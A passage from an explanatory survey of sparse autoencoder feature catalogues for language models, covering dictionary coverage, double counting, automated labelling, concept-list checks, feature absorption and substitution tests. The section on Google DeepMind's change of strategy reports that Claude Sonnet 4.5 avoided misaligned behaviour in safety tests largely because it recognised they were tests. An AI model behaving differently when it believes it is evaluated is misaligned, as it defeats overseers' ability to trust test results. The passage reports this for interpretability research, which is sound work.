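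Gemma 4 seems to have no such suite yet. He, Wang and colleagues discuss no open suite for it, and when Shabalin and Piotrowski examined a Gemma 4 model in October 2026, they looked at its neurons.

### Text, computing and storage

| Suite | Text | Computing and storage |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope | Similar to Gemma 1's pretraining text, 4 to 16 billion tokens per SAE | Over 20% of GPT-3's training compute, about 20 pebibytes of saved activations |
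| Llama Scope | SlimPajama, a public mix of web pages, books, papers and code | Activations generated during training and not saved |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Similar to Gemma 3's pretraining text, then chats | About 110 petabytes stored, over 1 trillion parameters trained |
| Qwen-Scope | Alibaba's in-house pretraining text | Activations with extreme lengths discarded |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages | 14 Nvidia H20 GPUs |

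The figures for Gemma Scope 2 come from Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the announcement that accompanied the release.

Most of the storage is for activation vectors. In Gemma 2 9B, each residual stream vector has 3,584 numbers of four bytes each, so eight billion tokens need about 115 terabytes for one site in one layer. Lieberum and colleagues saved the vectors to train many dictionaries on them. They calculated that keeping the data for 10 to 100 days typically costs less than a tenth as much as regenerating it once.

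He, Shu and colleagues ran the language model during SAE training and discarded each batch of activations after use. This wastes computation when several dictionaries need the same activations, but it lets an academic group train SAEs on an 8B model with a single A100 GPU.

Dictionaries for every layer can still handle some kinds of text poorly. The Gemma Scope dictionaries reconstruct activations best on formulaic mathematics problems and worst on Europarl, a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings. Lieberum and colleagues suspect this is because the training text was mostly English. A suite trained only on educational web pages may have larger gaps in coverage.

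Text length also affects reconstruction error. Llama Scope was trained on passages of at most 1,024 tokens. On documents of 8,192 tokens, the error over the last 1,024 tokens was 12% higher than on the training data. This increase is fairly mild, and the error had stopped growing by that point.

### Reconstruction quality by layer and site

The easiest site to reconstruct differs between suites. In Gemma Scope, the unexplained share of the variance is roughly the same at all three sites, but replacing the residual stream with its reconstruction raises the model's loss more than replacing an attention or MLP output. Gemma Scope 2 has the same pattern. Lieberum and colleagues point out that the residual stream carries everything earlier layers have computed, while a single MLP layer adds only a little to it. If the stream has length 10 and the addition has length 1, a 10% error in the stream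 is ten times as large as a 10% error in the addition.

Llama Scope's residual stream dictionaries, by contrast, generally did better on sparsity, variance explained and loss than those at other sites. He, Shu and colleagues suggest that some features are spread over several layers, so each layer's own output contains only a small, noisy part of them.

Their variance score is also more generous than the usual one:

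$$\text{EV} = 1 - \frac{\|x-\hat x\|^2}{\|x\|^2}$$

This formula compares the error with the vector's squared length rather than with how much the vector varies around its average. If the average vector accounts for half of the squared length, a dictionary that always outputs the average scores 50% on this formula and 0% on the usual measure. The formula could therefore give higher scores to sites with a large constant part, though that wouldn't explain the result for loss.

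He, Wang and colleagues found that attention outputs were the hardest site for the dictionaries in Qwen3-1.7B. At the other two sites, the dictionaries recovered most of the model's performance in the first two layers, did much worse in the next three, and gradually improved in later layers. The researchers think the dip may reflect a transitional stage where the model mixes features more heavily.

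For attention, their 65,000-feature dictionaries recovered performance less reliably than the 16,000-feature ones. The researchers attributed this to feature splitting and absorption. But a larger dictionary could match a smaller one by leaving the extra features unused, so worse reconstruction at the same sparsity suggests a training problem. A low score for a layer is therefore weak evidence that the layer itself is hard to catalogue.

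Transcoders have also given conflicting results. On Gemma 2 2B, they raised the loss more than MLP-output SAEs did at the same sparsity, while Dunefsky and colleagues had found the reverse in GPT-2 small. Lieberum and colleagues list several possible reasons, including Gemma's gated MLP layers, differences in training, and a mistake in one of the two implementations.

### Changes meant to fill gaps in the catalogue

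The Gemma suites remove weak activations, which descriptions tend to fit worst, with a function called JumpReLU. It gives each feature its own threshold $\theta$:

$$\text{JumpReLU}_\theta(z) = \begin{cases} z & \text{if } z > \theta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With a JumpReLU threshold of 0.5, an input of 0.3 becomes 0 and an input of 2 stays at 2. The training penalty counts active features instead of adding up their strengths, so it doesn't shrink strong activations. JumpReLU also lets a complicated token have more active features than a simple one, unlike a rule that keeps a fixed number of features. Llama Scope trains with the fixed-number rule and converts to thresholds afterwards.

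JumpReLU mainly improves reconstruction. Human raters found its features about as interpretable as those from two competing designs. Gemma Scope still had a cluster of features that fire on a very large share of tokens, and such features tend to be hard to describe. Gemma Scope 2 added a penalty on frequent firing, which eliminated all features active on more than 10% of tokens.

Gemma Scope 2 also uses Matryoshka training, the nested method that Nabeshima used to stop narrow features from leaving holes in broad ones. Google DeepMind says this resolves certain flaws in the first suite, but McDougall and colleagues list whether it resolves feature splitting as an open question.

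A cross-layer transcoder is meant to reduce duplication between layers. Each of its features reads from one layer and can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one, so one feature can replace several near-copies. But each feature needs a decoder direction for every layer it can write to, which takes a lot of memory and compute in deep models. A 26-layer model has 351 pairs of reading and writing layers, and a 62-layer model has 1,953. Google DeepMind released cross-layer transcoders only for the 270M and 1B models. The larger models have crosscoders, which are trained to find features shared across four layers of the residual stream.

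Dictionaries trained on a base model may also miss features of its chat version. Dictionaries trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B raised the chat version's loss only slightly more than dictionaries trained on the chat version itself, but left noticeably more variance unexplained. Lieberum and colleagues speculate that fine-tuning adds some chat features that have little effect on predicting the next token. Someone studying rare refusals or jailbreaks may need those features. For Gemma Scope 2, the team trained the base dictionaries further on Gemma's own replies to prompts from public chat collections.

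### Why feature totals overstate coverage

The most obvious double counting is between layers. A layer adds to the residual stream without erasing it, so a feature that one layer writes is often still present several layers later and gets a new entry in each layer's dictionary. When McDougall and colleagues tried to start a multi-layer dictionary by joining single-layer ones, they kept getting features from different layers that represented roughly the same concept. They solved this by working through the layers in order and, for each feature they chose, excluding the most similar features in later layers.

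The same feature can also appear at several sites. If an MLP layer writes information that the text is in French to the residual stream, the MLP-output dictionary, the transcoder and the residual stream dictionary may each have a feature for it. Each of these features may appear again in a dictionary of a different width.

Counting only the wider residual stream dictionaries, Llama Scope has 32 × 131,072, or 4.2 million, features. If a typical feature lasted for four layers, about 1 million of these would be distinct, or a twentieth of the advertised total. The four-layer figure is invented for this rough illustration, and Google DeepMind listed matching features across neighbouring layers as an open problem in both 2024 and 2025.

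Wider dictionaries do add some new features. He, Shu and colleagues examined a group of features related to wars, pandemics and other disasters. One feature in the wider dictionary fired only on Brexit, while its closest match in the narrower one was a general feature for historical movements. This is good evidence that the wider dictionary makes a distinction the narrower one lacks. But it is a single example from a group they chose to examine, so we can't infer from it how many of the additional 98,304 features are new.

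Some dictionary features duplicate individual neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski compared transcoder features with neurons and counted a match when both the input and output directions were close. In the later layers of Gemma 3, the share of features that matched a neuron rose from 5.9% in the 1B model to 37.1% in the 27B model. They also trained transcoders of increasing width on one layer of the 4B model. The share of neurons with at least one matching feature rose from 78% at 32,000 features to 93% at 256,000, and stayed about there up to a million. The matching features are therefore a fairly complete second copy of the neuron list, and adding the two catalogues together would count those neurons twice.

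Dead features also inflate the totals, by an amount that depends on the text. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, ran the 131,072-feature Gemma 2 9B dictionaries on 10 million tokens of web text. With the text cut into 256-token passages, 15% of the features per layer never fired. This fell to 5% with 1,024-token passages, the length used in training, and to 1% with short passages from the Pile, which is closer to the training data.

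Many features that look dead on one sample therefore do fire when given the right kind of text. But if they are specific to the training data, they may be of little use for studying other text. On the short passages of web text, 30% of the features fired at most 200 times in 10 million tokens. In the 16,000-feature dictionaries the figure was about 10%, which suggests that the extra features in the larger dictionaries are more specific to the training data.

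Newer suites report fewer dead features. *Qwen-Scope* reports a negligible number in almost all its dictionaries. The Llama Scope team aimed for about 10% inactive features but checked this on only 100,000 tokens, a hundredth of the sample used for Claude 3 Sonnet, so rare features would have looked dead.

### Labels for millions of features

Logan Smith spent about two minutes on each feature when checking a dictionary by hand. At that rate, one person would need more than 500 working years to check Gemma Scope's 33.9 million features. Paulo and colleagues built an open-source pipeline that labels features with language models. For each feature, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct receives 40 passages of 32 tokens, with the activating tokens marked and their activation strengths listed, and writes a short description.

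This costs about $200 per million features, or roughly $6,800 for all of Gemma Scope. Transluce paid about 230 times as much per neuron for its catalogue of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but that price included writing many candidate descriptions and choosing between them.

As with neurons, descriptions based only on the strongest activations often miss much of what makes a feature fire. But when the examples came evenly from all levels of activation, some descriptions became too broad to be meaningful. Short passages also don't show patterns that span more than 32 tokens, such as when a feature tracks the topic of a whole document.

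Scoring is the harder part. OpenAI's simulation method predicts an activation for every token, which is expensive. Paulo and colleagues argue that for features that are nearly always off, most of the information lies in whether they fire at all. They propose four cheaper tests of this:

- *Detection.* A language model reads the description and judges which passages activate the feature.
- *Fuzzing.* The passages have some tokens marked, and the model judges whether the marks are on the right tokens.
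- *Surprisal.* If the description is good, reading it should help a language model predict the activating passages more than the others.
- *Embedding.* A small model turns the description and the passages into vectors, and the activating passages should be closest to the description, as in a search engine.

A description can do well on fuzzing and badly on detection. Suppose a feature fires on "bank" only in articles about rivers. The description "the word *bank*" would identify the right token in every activating passage, but it would also wrongly predict that the feature fires in articles about finance.

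The fifth test looks at what a feature does. One feature in layer 32 of Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words about reputation, but has no simple description in terms of the text that activates it. To score such a feature, the pipeline generates text with and without pushing the feature, and measures how much more plausible the description $z$ becomes to a language model:

$$S = \text{average of } \big[\log p(z \mid \text{text with the push}) - \log p(z \mid \text{ordinary text})\big]$$

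If $z$ has probability 0.2 given the pushed text and 0.05 given ordinary text, that pair contributes log 4, or about 1.39. Paulo and colleagues compare features only when they are pushed equally hard, because a strong enough push makes the model repeat the same thing whatever the prompt, and such repetition is easy to describe.

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) later applied the same pipeline to its own features and reported median accuracies of 0.75 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing, similar to those in the original work. If half the passages are activating, guessing would score 0.5, so a typical label falls about halfway between chance and a perfect score. Features with more specific meanings tended to score higher.

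People have checked very few of the labels. For Llama Scope, He, Shu and colleagues had GPT-4o describe 768 features and rate each from 1 to 5 for how clear its pattern was. Half came from ordinary SAEs trained for comparison. The other 384 came from the suite's own design and make up about 1 in 55,000 of its features. The researchers then read a subset themselves and judged about 10% uninterpretable. They didn't distinguish between scores of 2 and 5, so "interpretable" includes features with only a loose theme. They also based the ratings on only the 20 strongest contexts for each feature and didn't test whether the description predicts anything on new text.

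Gemma Scope's human ratings cover samples from three layers of the 9B model. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues used a language model instead of human raters, with a test much like detection. Features that rarely fire scored somewhat better than those that fire often. This is encouraging because most features are rare, but a rare feature's firings may just be easier to distinguish from other text.

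At $200 per million, labelling every feature would cost a few thousand dollars for the smaller suites and about $69,000 for Gemma Scope 2's 345 million features for the 27B models. By comparison, people have checked very few labels. The samples support rough estimates for a few dictionaries, but provide little evidence about whether any particular label is right or about the layers and sites that nobody sampled.

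### Google DeepMind's change of strategy

Around the start of December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had given up complete reverse engineering as its main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team describes a move to problems with more direct benefits for AI safety, where it can measure progress on a concrete task. Neel Nanda, who leads the team, made the same case in a 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*.

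Several of the reasons affect whether a catalogue can be completed. The team thought that dictionaries still had a significant reconstruction error that "shows no signs of going away". Features spread across layers remained a problem. When a researcher deletes a component, the rest of the model often compensates, which makes it hard to tell what the component was doing. The behaviour that matters now often involves long chains of reasoning and many tool calls, so explaining a single prediction covers less of it than it used to.

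The team also criticized how it had measured its own work. It had spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, without knowing how low the error needed to be or what reducing it would make possible. It learned more from practical tests. For example, the team had expected classifiers built from a few SAE features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not.

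The post's main example is from Anthropic, whose model Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in some safety tests, largely because it recognised that they were tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition, misaligned behaviour appeared about 8% of the time. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAE features did no better. This is a fair argument against using a dictionary when the researcher already knows what to look for, but a weak one against using it to find things nobody has thought of. The team itself still considers SAEs a powerful tool for that.

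*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* calls complete reverse engineering one bet among several and says that more time and investment might make it work. One commenter objected that asking for a payoff within ten years would have ruled out the work of Newton and Darwin, who could not have predicted what their theories would be good for. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental approaches. The disagreement is mostly about how to spend researchers' time. The technical complaint about reconstruction error holds whichever commenter is right, but it applies only to dictionaries, not to catalogues of neurons.

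Google DeepMind still released Gemma Scope 2 on December 19, less than three weeks later. The company hopes researchers will use the suite to study jailbreaks, hallucinations, flattery and cases where a model's stated reasoning differs from what happens inside it. Researchers had already used the first suite to study hallucination and to uncover information that a model withheld.

The Qwen suites are even more practical. When a Qwen model switched to Chinese while answering in English, the Qwen Team looked for the most active features, found one for Chinese text, and stopped the switching by suppressing it. The team also uses features to classify toxic text and design training data, and compares which features two benchmarks activate to estimate whether they test the same abilities. He, Wang and colleagues used features from their suite to make models refuse requests.

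Unlike most of these uses, the benchmark comparison relies on the dictionary as a whole. It treats each active feature as a small ability, so duplicated features would make two benchmarks look more alike or more different than they are. It would also miss any ability that has no feature.

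## Checking a catalogue against lists of known concepts

Researchers look for gaps in a catalogue by picking concepts that the model can clearly use, or should be able to use, and checking whether the catalogue has a feature for each one.

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues checked a catalogue of Claude 3 Sonnet's features against lists of known concepts. Other researchers have done the same with board games and spelling, where the right answers are exact.

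### Looking for London boroughs in Claude 3 Sonnet

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries on the residual stream halfway through Sonnet, where they expected to find abstract features. The training text resembled Sonnet's pretraining data but contained no chats or images. Each dictionary had fewer than 300 features active on an average token and explained at least 65% of the variance.

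| Dictionary | Features | Dead | Alive (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1M | 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4M | 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 34M | 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

The largest dictionary has eight times as many features as the middle one, but only about four times as many that are alive.

The team checked each concept in four steps:

1. Give Sonnet a phrase that names the concept, such as "The physicist Richard Feynman", and record which features fire on the last token.
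2. Keep the five that fire most strongly.
3. Have Sonnet write an explanation of what each of the five responds to.
4. Have a person judge whether any explanation specifically names the concept, or part of it, as the most important thing the feature responds to.

The fourth step needed a rule for borderline explanations. An explanation about mid-20th-century physicists "such as Richard Feynman" would fail, but one about such physicists, "especially Richard Feynman", would barely pass. Most cases were much clearer.

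Sonnet could list all 32 London boroughs when asked, and it could name tens of streets in many of them. But in the largest dictionary, the team found features for only about 60% of the boroughs, leaving about 13 without a recognisable entry.

The procedure could miss features that exist. A borough would count as missing if its feature came sixth in strength, or if Sonnet explained the feature badly. The procedure was also lenient in one way, because a borough passed if one explanation named it, and nobody checked whether the feature fires whenever that borough comes up.

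### How common a concept has to be

Templeton and colleagues then asked what determines whether a concept gets a feature. They took 100 to 200 concepts from each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and foods (fruits and vegetables). They chose single words with few other common meanings and counted how often each appeared in text similar to the dictionaries' training data. The counts were imperfect, since a search for the element "lead" also finds the verb.

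Elements that the text mentions often almost always had a feature, while those it mentions rarely or never did not. In all four categories, the larger dictionaries had features for rarer concepts. For each dictionary, the chance of finding a feature rose along an S-shaped curve as concepts became more common, and it passed 50% at a frequency slightly below one over the number of alive features:

$$f_{50} \lesssim \frac{1}{N_{\text{alive}}}$$

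When the team rescaled the frequencies by the number of alive features, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided.

The largest dictionary has 12 million alive features, so its threshold is about one mention in 12 million tokens. A vegetable that appears once in 5 million tokens would probably have a feature in that dictionary, but probably not in the other two, whose thresholds are near one in 2.7 million and one in 1 million.

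Under the rule, a dictionary would need about a billion alive features to have one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens. That is more than 80 times as many as the largest dictionary has. If 65% of the features still died, the dictionary would need nearly 3 billion in total. The amount of training text would also have to grow in proportion to the number of features if an autoencoder needs some fixed number of examples to learn a concept. Compute scales with features times text, so a single layer would take about 83 × 83, or nearly 7,000, times as much compute.

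Templeton and colleagues speculated that the rule may come from Zipf's law, under which the *n*-th most common item in a collection has a frequency of roughly $c/n$. If a dictionary had one feature for each of the $N$ most common concepts, the rarest concept it covered would have frequency $c/N$. This explains why the threshold falls as the dictionary grows, but not why $c$ is close to 1. Real dictionaries also don't have exactly one feature per concept. The smallest dictionary has one feature for San Francisco, and the largest has eleven narrower ones in its place.

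The number of alive features is uncertain for rare concepts. A feature that fires at random, on average once in 12 million tokens, has a 43% chance ($e^{-10/12}$) of staying silent throughout the 10 million tokens that the team used to identify dead features, so some features counted as dead may work. The threshold rule comes from three dictionaries for one layer of one model, and the billion-token case lies far outside the range the team measured.

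### What a missing feature could mean

The model may express a concept through several features at once. Templeton and colleagues give the example of New York City, which a dictionary could pick out with one feature for large cities that aren't capitals and another for places in New York state. If the missing boroughs work like this, the dictionary still contains the information, but a reader would have to know which entries to combine.

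How often this happens seems to depend on the type of autoencoder. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) tested 15 concepts from photographs and Yelp reviews, such as chain saws and four-star ratings. With ReLU autoencoders, the type Anthropic used, 13 of the 15 were easiest to detect by requiring several features to fire together. When the comparison also included autoencoders that keep only the *k* largest activations, a single feature from one of those gave the best result for 12 of the 15. A concept can therefore have its own feature in one autoencoder's dictionary but not in another's, even when the model itself is unchanged.

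The effect of frequency is also ambiguous. The dictionaries were trained on text very similar to Sonnet's, so concepts that were rare in one were rare in the other. A rare fruit might lack a feature because the autoencoder saw too few examples, or because Sonnet never formed a distinct concept of it. Templeton and colleagues could not separate these explanations, but it would help to train another dictionary on text that mentions the rare fruits much more often, while leaving the model unchanged. The refusal features missing from dictionaries trained without chats show that the dictionary's training text can matter. The boroughs are stronger evidence of a gap than the fruits, because the team confirmed that Sonnet knows them.

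Even when a feature matches a concept, the name may fit only its strongest activations. Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's largest model at the time, rated about 1,000 activations for each of four features on a scale from 0 (irrelevant to the description) to 3 (a clean match). Strong activations matched the descriptions well, but weak ones matched less well. The feature for the Golden Gate Bridge also fires weakly on other San Francisco landmarks and on similar bridges. The feature for transport infrastructure fires weakly on mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use.

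The team had more trouble measuring whether a feature fires on all the text it should. As a basic check, they gave the model the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages. The Golden Gate Bridge feature had the highest average activation every time. This is reassuring for that feature, but the team had picked it and three others for their simple interpretations.

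Templeton and colleagues thought they were quite likely "orders of magnitude short" of finding all the features, even in the middle layer, and had no estimate of the total. They also questioned whether it was right to think in terms of counting towards a total.

### Board games with a known position

Board games have a much better answer key than a subject like London, because the moves determine the exact position. *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) used two eight-layer transformers, one trained on 16 million human chess games and the other on 20 million random Othello games. Each model was given only lists of moves and trained to predict the next one, yet both learned to keep track of the board. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations with the right answers supplied, can read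 the pieces from the residual stream almost perfectly.

The researchers listed 768 facts about a chess position, one for each of the 12 kinds of piece on each of the 64 squares, and 128 facts about an Othello position. They also listed some strategic facts about chess, such as whether a piece is pinned. They then trained more than 500 dictionaries for each game on the residual stream after the sixth layer and scored them in two ways.

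*Coverage* looks for the single best feature for each fact. It uses the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (how often the fact is true when the feature fires) with recall $R$ (how often the feature fires when the fact is true):

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}, \qquad \text{Coverage} = \frac{1}{|G|}\sum_{g \in G}\ \max_{i}\ F_1(\text{feature } i,\ \text{fact } g)$$

$G$ is the list of facts. A feature counts as firing when its activation exceeds some fraction of its maximum. The researchers tried ten fractions and kept the best.

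*Board reconstruction* tests features in combination. The researchers used 1,000 games to find every feature that signals a fact with at least 95% precision. On another 1,000 games, they predicted that a fact was true whenever any of its features fired, and compared the resulting board with the real one.

| Score | Dictionary, random model | Dictionary, trained model | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
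| Chess coverage | 0.11 | 0.48 | 0.98 |
| Othello coverage | 0.27 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Chess reconstruction | 0.01 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Othello reconstruction | 0.08 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

These are the best scores for each method. For the random model, which is a control, the researchers trained a dictionary on a transformer with random weights. The trained models score far higher, so the dictionaries are picking up what the models learned about the board.

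Coverage of 0.48 is an average, so it doesn't mean that 48% of the facts have a feature. It would be the same if every fact had one mediocre feature. The gap between coverage and reconstruction suggests that many features are precise but narrow. Suppose a knight is on f3 in 1,000 positions, and five features each fire on a different 180 of them and nowhere else. Each feature has perfect precision but a recall of only 0.18, so its F1 score is 0.31. Together they fire on 900 of the 1,000 positions, for an F1 score of 0.95.

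This makes it more plausible that several of Sonnet's features together cover some of the missing boroughs. In chess, though, even the combined features do much worse than the probe, so some of the model's information about the board is either missing from the dictionary or not recoverable by this rule. Karvonen and colleagues caution that another way of combining features could give quite different results.

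They also found that dictionaries with 8,192 features beat those with 4,096 on both scores, although the usual measures of sparsity and loss had shown no difference. Checking against a list of known concepts can show progress that doesn't appear in reconstruction scores. But the list includes only concepts the researchers thought of, and the model may not use "knight on f3" as a unit. For example, the features they could interpret usually described the board relative to the player about to move, as in "my king is pinned" rather than "the white king is pinned".

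In *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Zhang (2026) started from the features instead and checked whether each had a matching concept. Zhang trained transcoders and sparse autoencoders on a six-layer model that plays Othello on a smaller, 6-by-6 board, then trained a decision tree for each feature to predict when the feature fires from a hand-written list of yes-or-no facts about the game.

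The trees predicted 58.1% of the transcoder features almost perfectly (F1 score above 0.99) in the first layer, but only 1.8% in the last. For the autoencoders, the share fell from 35.8% to 6.8%. Poor reconstruction is an unlikely cause, because the model still picked legal moves 99.3–99.6% of the time with the dictionaries in place, compared with 99.62% without them.

Zhang also tried random forests, which combine many trees and can capture more complicated rules, but they seldom helped. Zhang classed more than 70% of features as fully explained by a single tree. This must have used a looser standard than 0.99, since no layer had more than 58.1% of its features at that level. The listed facts could not adequately describe another 13–20%. So even in a small game with simple rules, a researcher's list of concepts can miss a sizeable share of what a dictionary contains, and the dictionary can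 also lack some of the listed concepts.

### Features with holes in them

The test on Sonnet treated each concept as either present or missing. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found in *A is for Absorption* that many concepts were only partly present. They studied feature absorption, in which a general feature fails to fire on cases that a narrower feature has taken over, as when Nabeshima's "female words" feature missed the name Lily.

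Chanin and colleagues tested the Gemma Scope dictionaries on a known concept, the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma 2 2B a few words with their first letters, then asked it for the first letter of a new word. They trained a linear probe for each letter and looked in the dictionaries for the feature closest to each probe. These features were clearly related to first letters, but no dictionary identified first letters as well as the probes did. Features in sparser dictionaries tended to be precise but miss many words, while those in less sparse dictionaries tended to catch more words but also fire on wrong ones.

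Feature 6510 in one layer-3 dictionary is typical. It looks like a feature for words that start with S, and it classifies them with an F1 score of 0.81. But it doesn't fire on "short", even though the probe classifies this word correctly and the model can spell it. Feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead.

Feature 1085 also contains a little of the "starts with S" direction. Its cosine similarity with that direction is 0.12, about a fifth of feature 6510's. But 1085 fires about five times as strongly on "short" as 6510 does on other S words, so it adds about as much of the S direction to the residual stream. When the researchers deleted 1085, the model's preference for S over the other letters dropped sharply. When they first removed the S direction from 1085 and then deleted what was left, that preference barely changed. The model was therefore getting the first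 letter of "short" from a feature that any reader would simply label "short".

The pressure for sparsity causes this. Chanin and colleagues showed it with four artificial features at right angles. One was on 25% of the time and the others 5% each. When the features were independent, an autoencoder with four slots recovered them perfectly. The researchers then made one of the rarer features appear only alongside the common one, just as "short" appears only when a word starts with S. The common feature's slot stopped firing whenever that rarer feature was on, and the rarer feature's slot learned the sum of both directions.

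With decoder directions of length one, the ideal solution has an average penalty of 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30. In the absorbed solution, the common feature fires on the remaining 20% of inputs at strength 1, and the combined feature fires on 5% at strength √2, for a penalty of about 0.27. Both solutions reconstruct the input perfectly, so the lower penalty favours the absorbed solution, in which the common feature doesn't fire on the 5% of inputs where the combined feature does.

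To measure how common this is, the researchers took words that the probe classified correctly but that activated none of the main features for the letter. They counted a word as a case of absorption if one other feature had by far the largest effect on the model's answer and pointed at least slightly in the probe's direction. The absorption rate is the number of these cases divided by the number of words the probe classified correctly, because the model clearly has the information for those words.

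Every dictionary they tested had some absorption, including their own for Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. Their rate is probably an underlying underestimate, because it leaves out cases where absorption is spread across several features or where the main feature still fires weakly. The measure also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma 2 2B, because by then attention has moved the spelling information to a later token. *SAEBench* (2025), a widely used set of tests for autoencoders, avoids this limit by measuring how much each feature contributes along the probe's direction instead of deleting features. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the test from letters to families of concepts in GPT-2 and measures partial absorption.

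Absorption was worse in wider dictionaries, which complicates the threshold rule from Sonnet. A larger dictionary has features for rarer words, and each new word feature can stop a broader feature from firing on that word. The Sonnet test would not detect these gaps. "Starts with S" would count as covered if the prompt used "sand" and as missing if it used "short".

Absorption also means that when a general feature doesn't fire, the information may still be present, as *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) points out. Someone using a dictionary to check for deception, for instance, would need to know that no narrower feature had absorbed some of the cases.

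### Wider lists and invented features

The 2026 tests use longer lists of concepts, but on image models and small language models rather than current production models. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) compares dictionaries for the image models CLIP and DINOv2 with labels people gave to photographs in two collections. One collection has labels for 312 attributes of birds, such as the pattern on the belly, and the other has labels for the objects in everyday scenes.

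For each label, they chose the best-matching feature, set aside the images it covered, and looked for another feature to cover the rest, using up to three in total. These groups consistently matched the labels better than single features did, but all the dictionaries still scored well below linear probes. The method predicts a label when any feature in the group fires, so it can find a concept split across several narrow features. It would do badly on a concept that needs two broad features at once, such as a striped belly in a dictionary with one feature for stripes and another for bellies.

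Larger dictionaries also produced more matches by chance, because there were more features to choose from. Even an untrained autoencoder matched the labels better as its size increased, so Klotz and colleagues subtracted its score. They then used an image generator to change one thing in a picture, such as a bird's breast from plain to spotted, and checked whether the matching features turned on or off. For one type of autoencoder, matches on the bird labels kept improving up to 2,048 features, while the response to edited images peaked early and then fell sharply. Some of the apparent gain in coverage probably came from features for things that tend to accompany the attribute, rather than for the attribute itself.

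For language models, the broadest list is a set of 113 classification tasks. The test selects the features that best distinguish the two classes in each task and trains a small classifier on them. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran this test on a Gemma Scope dictionary of about 65,000 features for the middle of Gemma 2 2B. The average accuracy was 76.3% with one feature per task and 80.0% with five. An older version of the test with only five datasets gave 72.2% with one feature and 85.2% with five for the same dictionary.

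Repeating the tests with new random seeds changed the scores by about a percentage point at most, so noise doesn't explain the difference. The choice of list affects the results much more. Results on the older list suggest that concepts are usually spread over several features, while those on the longer list suggest that extra features add little. Chanin found the version with the longer list the most reliable of the benchmarks he audited, but even that version was poor at distinguishing variants of the same type of autoencoder.

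People chose the concepts on all these lists. The only way to have a complete list is to invent the features. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) generates artificial activations from 16,384 known features, some much more common than others. Two-thirds of them belong to hierarchies, in which a narrow feature can fire only when its broader parent does. Chanin trained dictionaries of 4,096 features on this data and assumed that they would learn roughly the 4,096 most common features in it. This assumption resembles the threshold rule from Sonnet, but it adds no evidence for that rule.

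In a simpler artificial setting, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as the true features and gave each dictionary exactly 3,200 slots. Three common types of autoencoder explained 67–73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true features. Sonnet's dictionaries also explained at least 65% of the variance, so that figure alone is little evidence of how many of the model's own features they contain. The artificial task is hard because about 20 features are mixed into every 100 numbers, but a fourth type of autoencoder recovered nearly all the features in one version of the experiment.

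## Replacing the model's activations with the catalogue's version

A substitution test runs the model on a dictionary's reconstruction in place of its own activations. If the reconstruction lacks information that the later layers use, the model's predictions get worse. The test can therefore detect missing information that nobody has named, while a list of known concepts can reveal only the gaps that someone thought to look for.

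The damage shows up as a rise in loss, or as Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the original next-token probabilities $p$ with the new ones $q$:

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_t p_t \ln \frac{p_t}{q_t}$$

Loss depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next, while KL divergence compares the model's original and new probabilities for every possible token. It is zero when the two sets of predictions are identical. If the model originally gave two tokens 80% and 20% and gives them 60% and 40% after the replacement, the divergence is 0.09.

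The test gives an upper limit on how much of the model's behaviour someone could predict by reading the catalogue, because it uses the features' exact activations instead of their descriptions.

### A rise in loss as lost training compute

A rise of 0.12 in loss means little by itself. Restating it as the training compute of an equally good model, as Gao and colleagues suggested, requires a scaling law, which is a curve fitted to the losses of models trained with different amounts of compute. Here is an invented one:

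$$L(c) = 1.7 + 0.3\,c^{-0.15}$$

where $c$ is a share of the full model's training compute, and 1.7 is the loss that would remain however much compute anyone spent. The full model ($c = 1$) has a loss of 2.0. Suppose inserting a dictionary raises this to 2.12. Then

$$0.42 = 0.3\,c^{-0.15} \quad\Rightarrow\quad c = \left(\frac{0.3}{0.42}\right)^{1/0.15} \approx 0.11$$

With the dictionary inserted, the model predicts about as well as one trained with 11% of the compute. But if zeroing the layer would have raised the loss to 11.0, the same dictionary's "loss recovered" score is 98.7%.

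The same rise in loss is equivalent to a smaller proportional cut in compute for a weaker model. On this curve, a rise from 3.0 to 3.12 is equivalent to keeping 56% of the compute. The curve flattens as models improve, so lowering a strong model's loss by a hundredth takes a lot of training.

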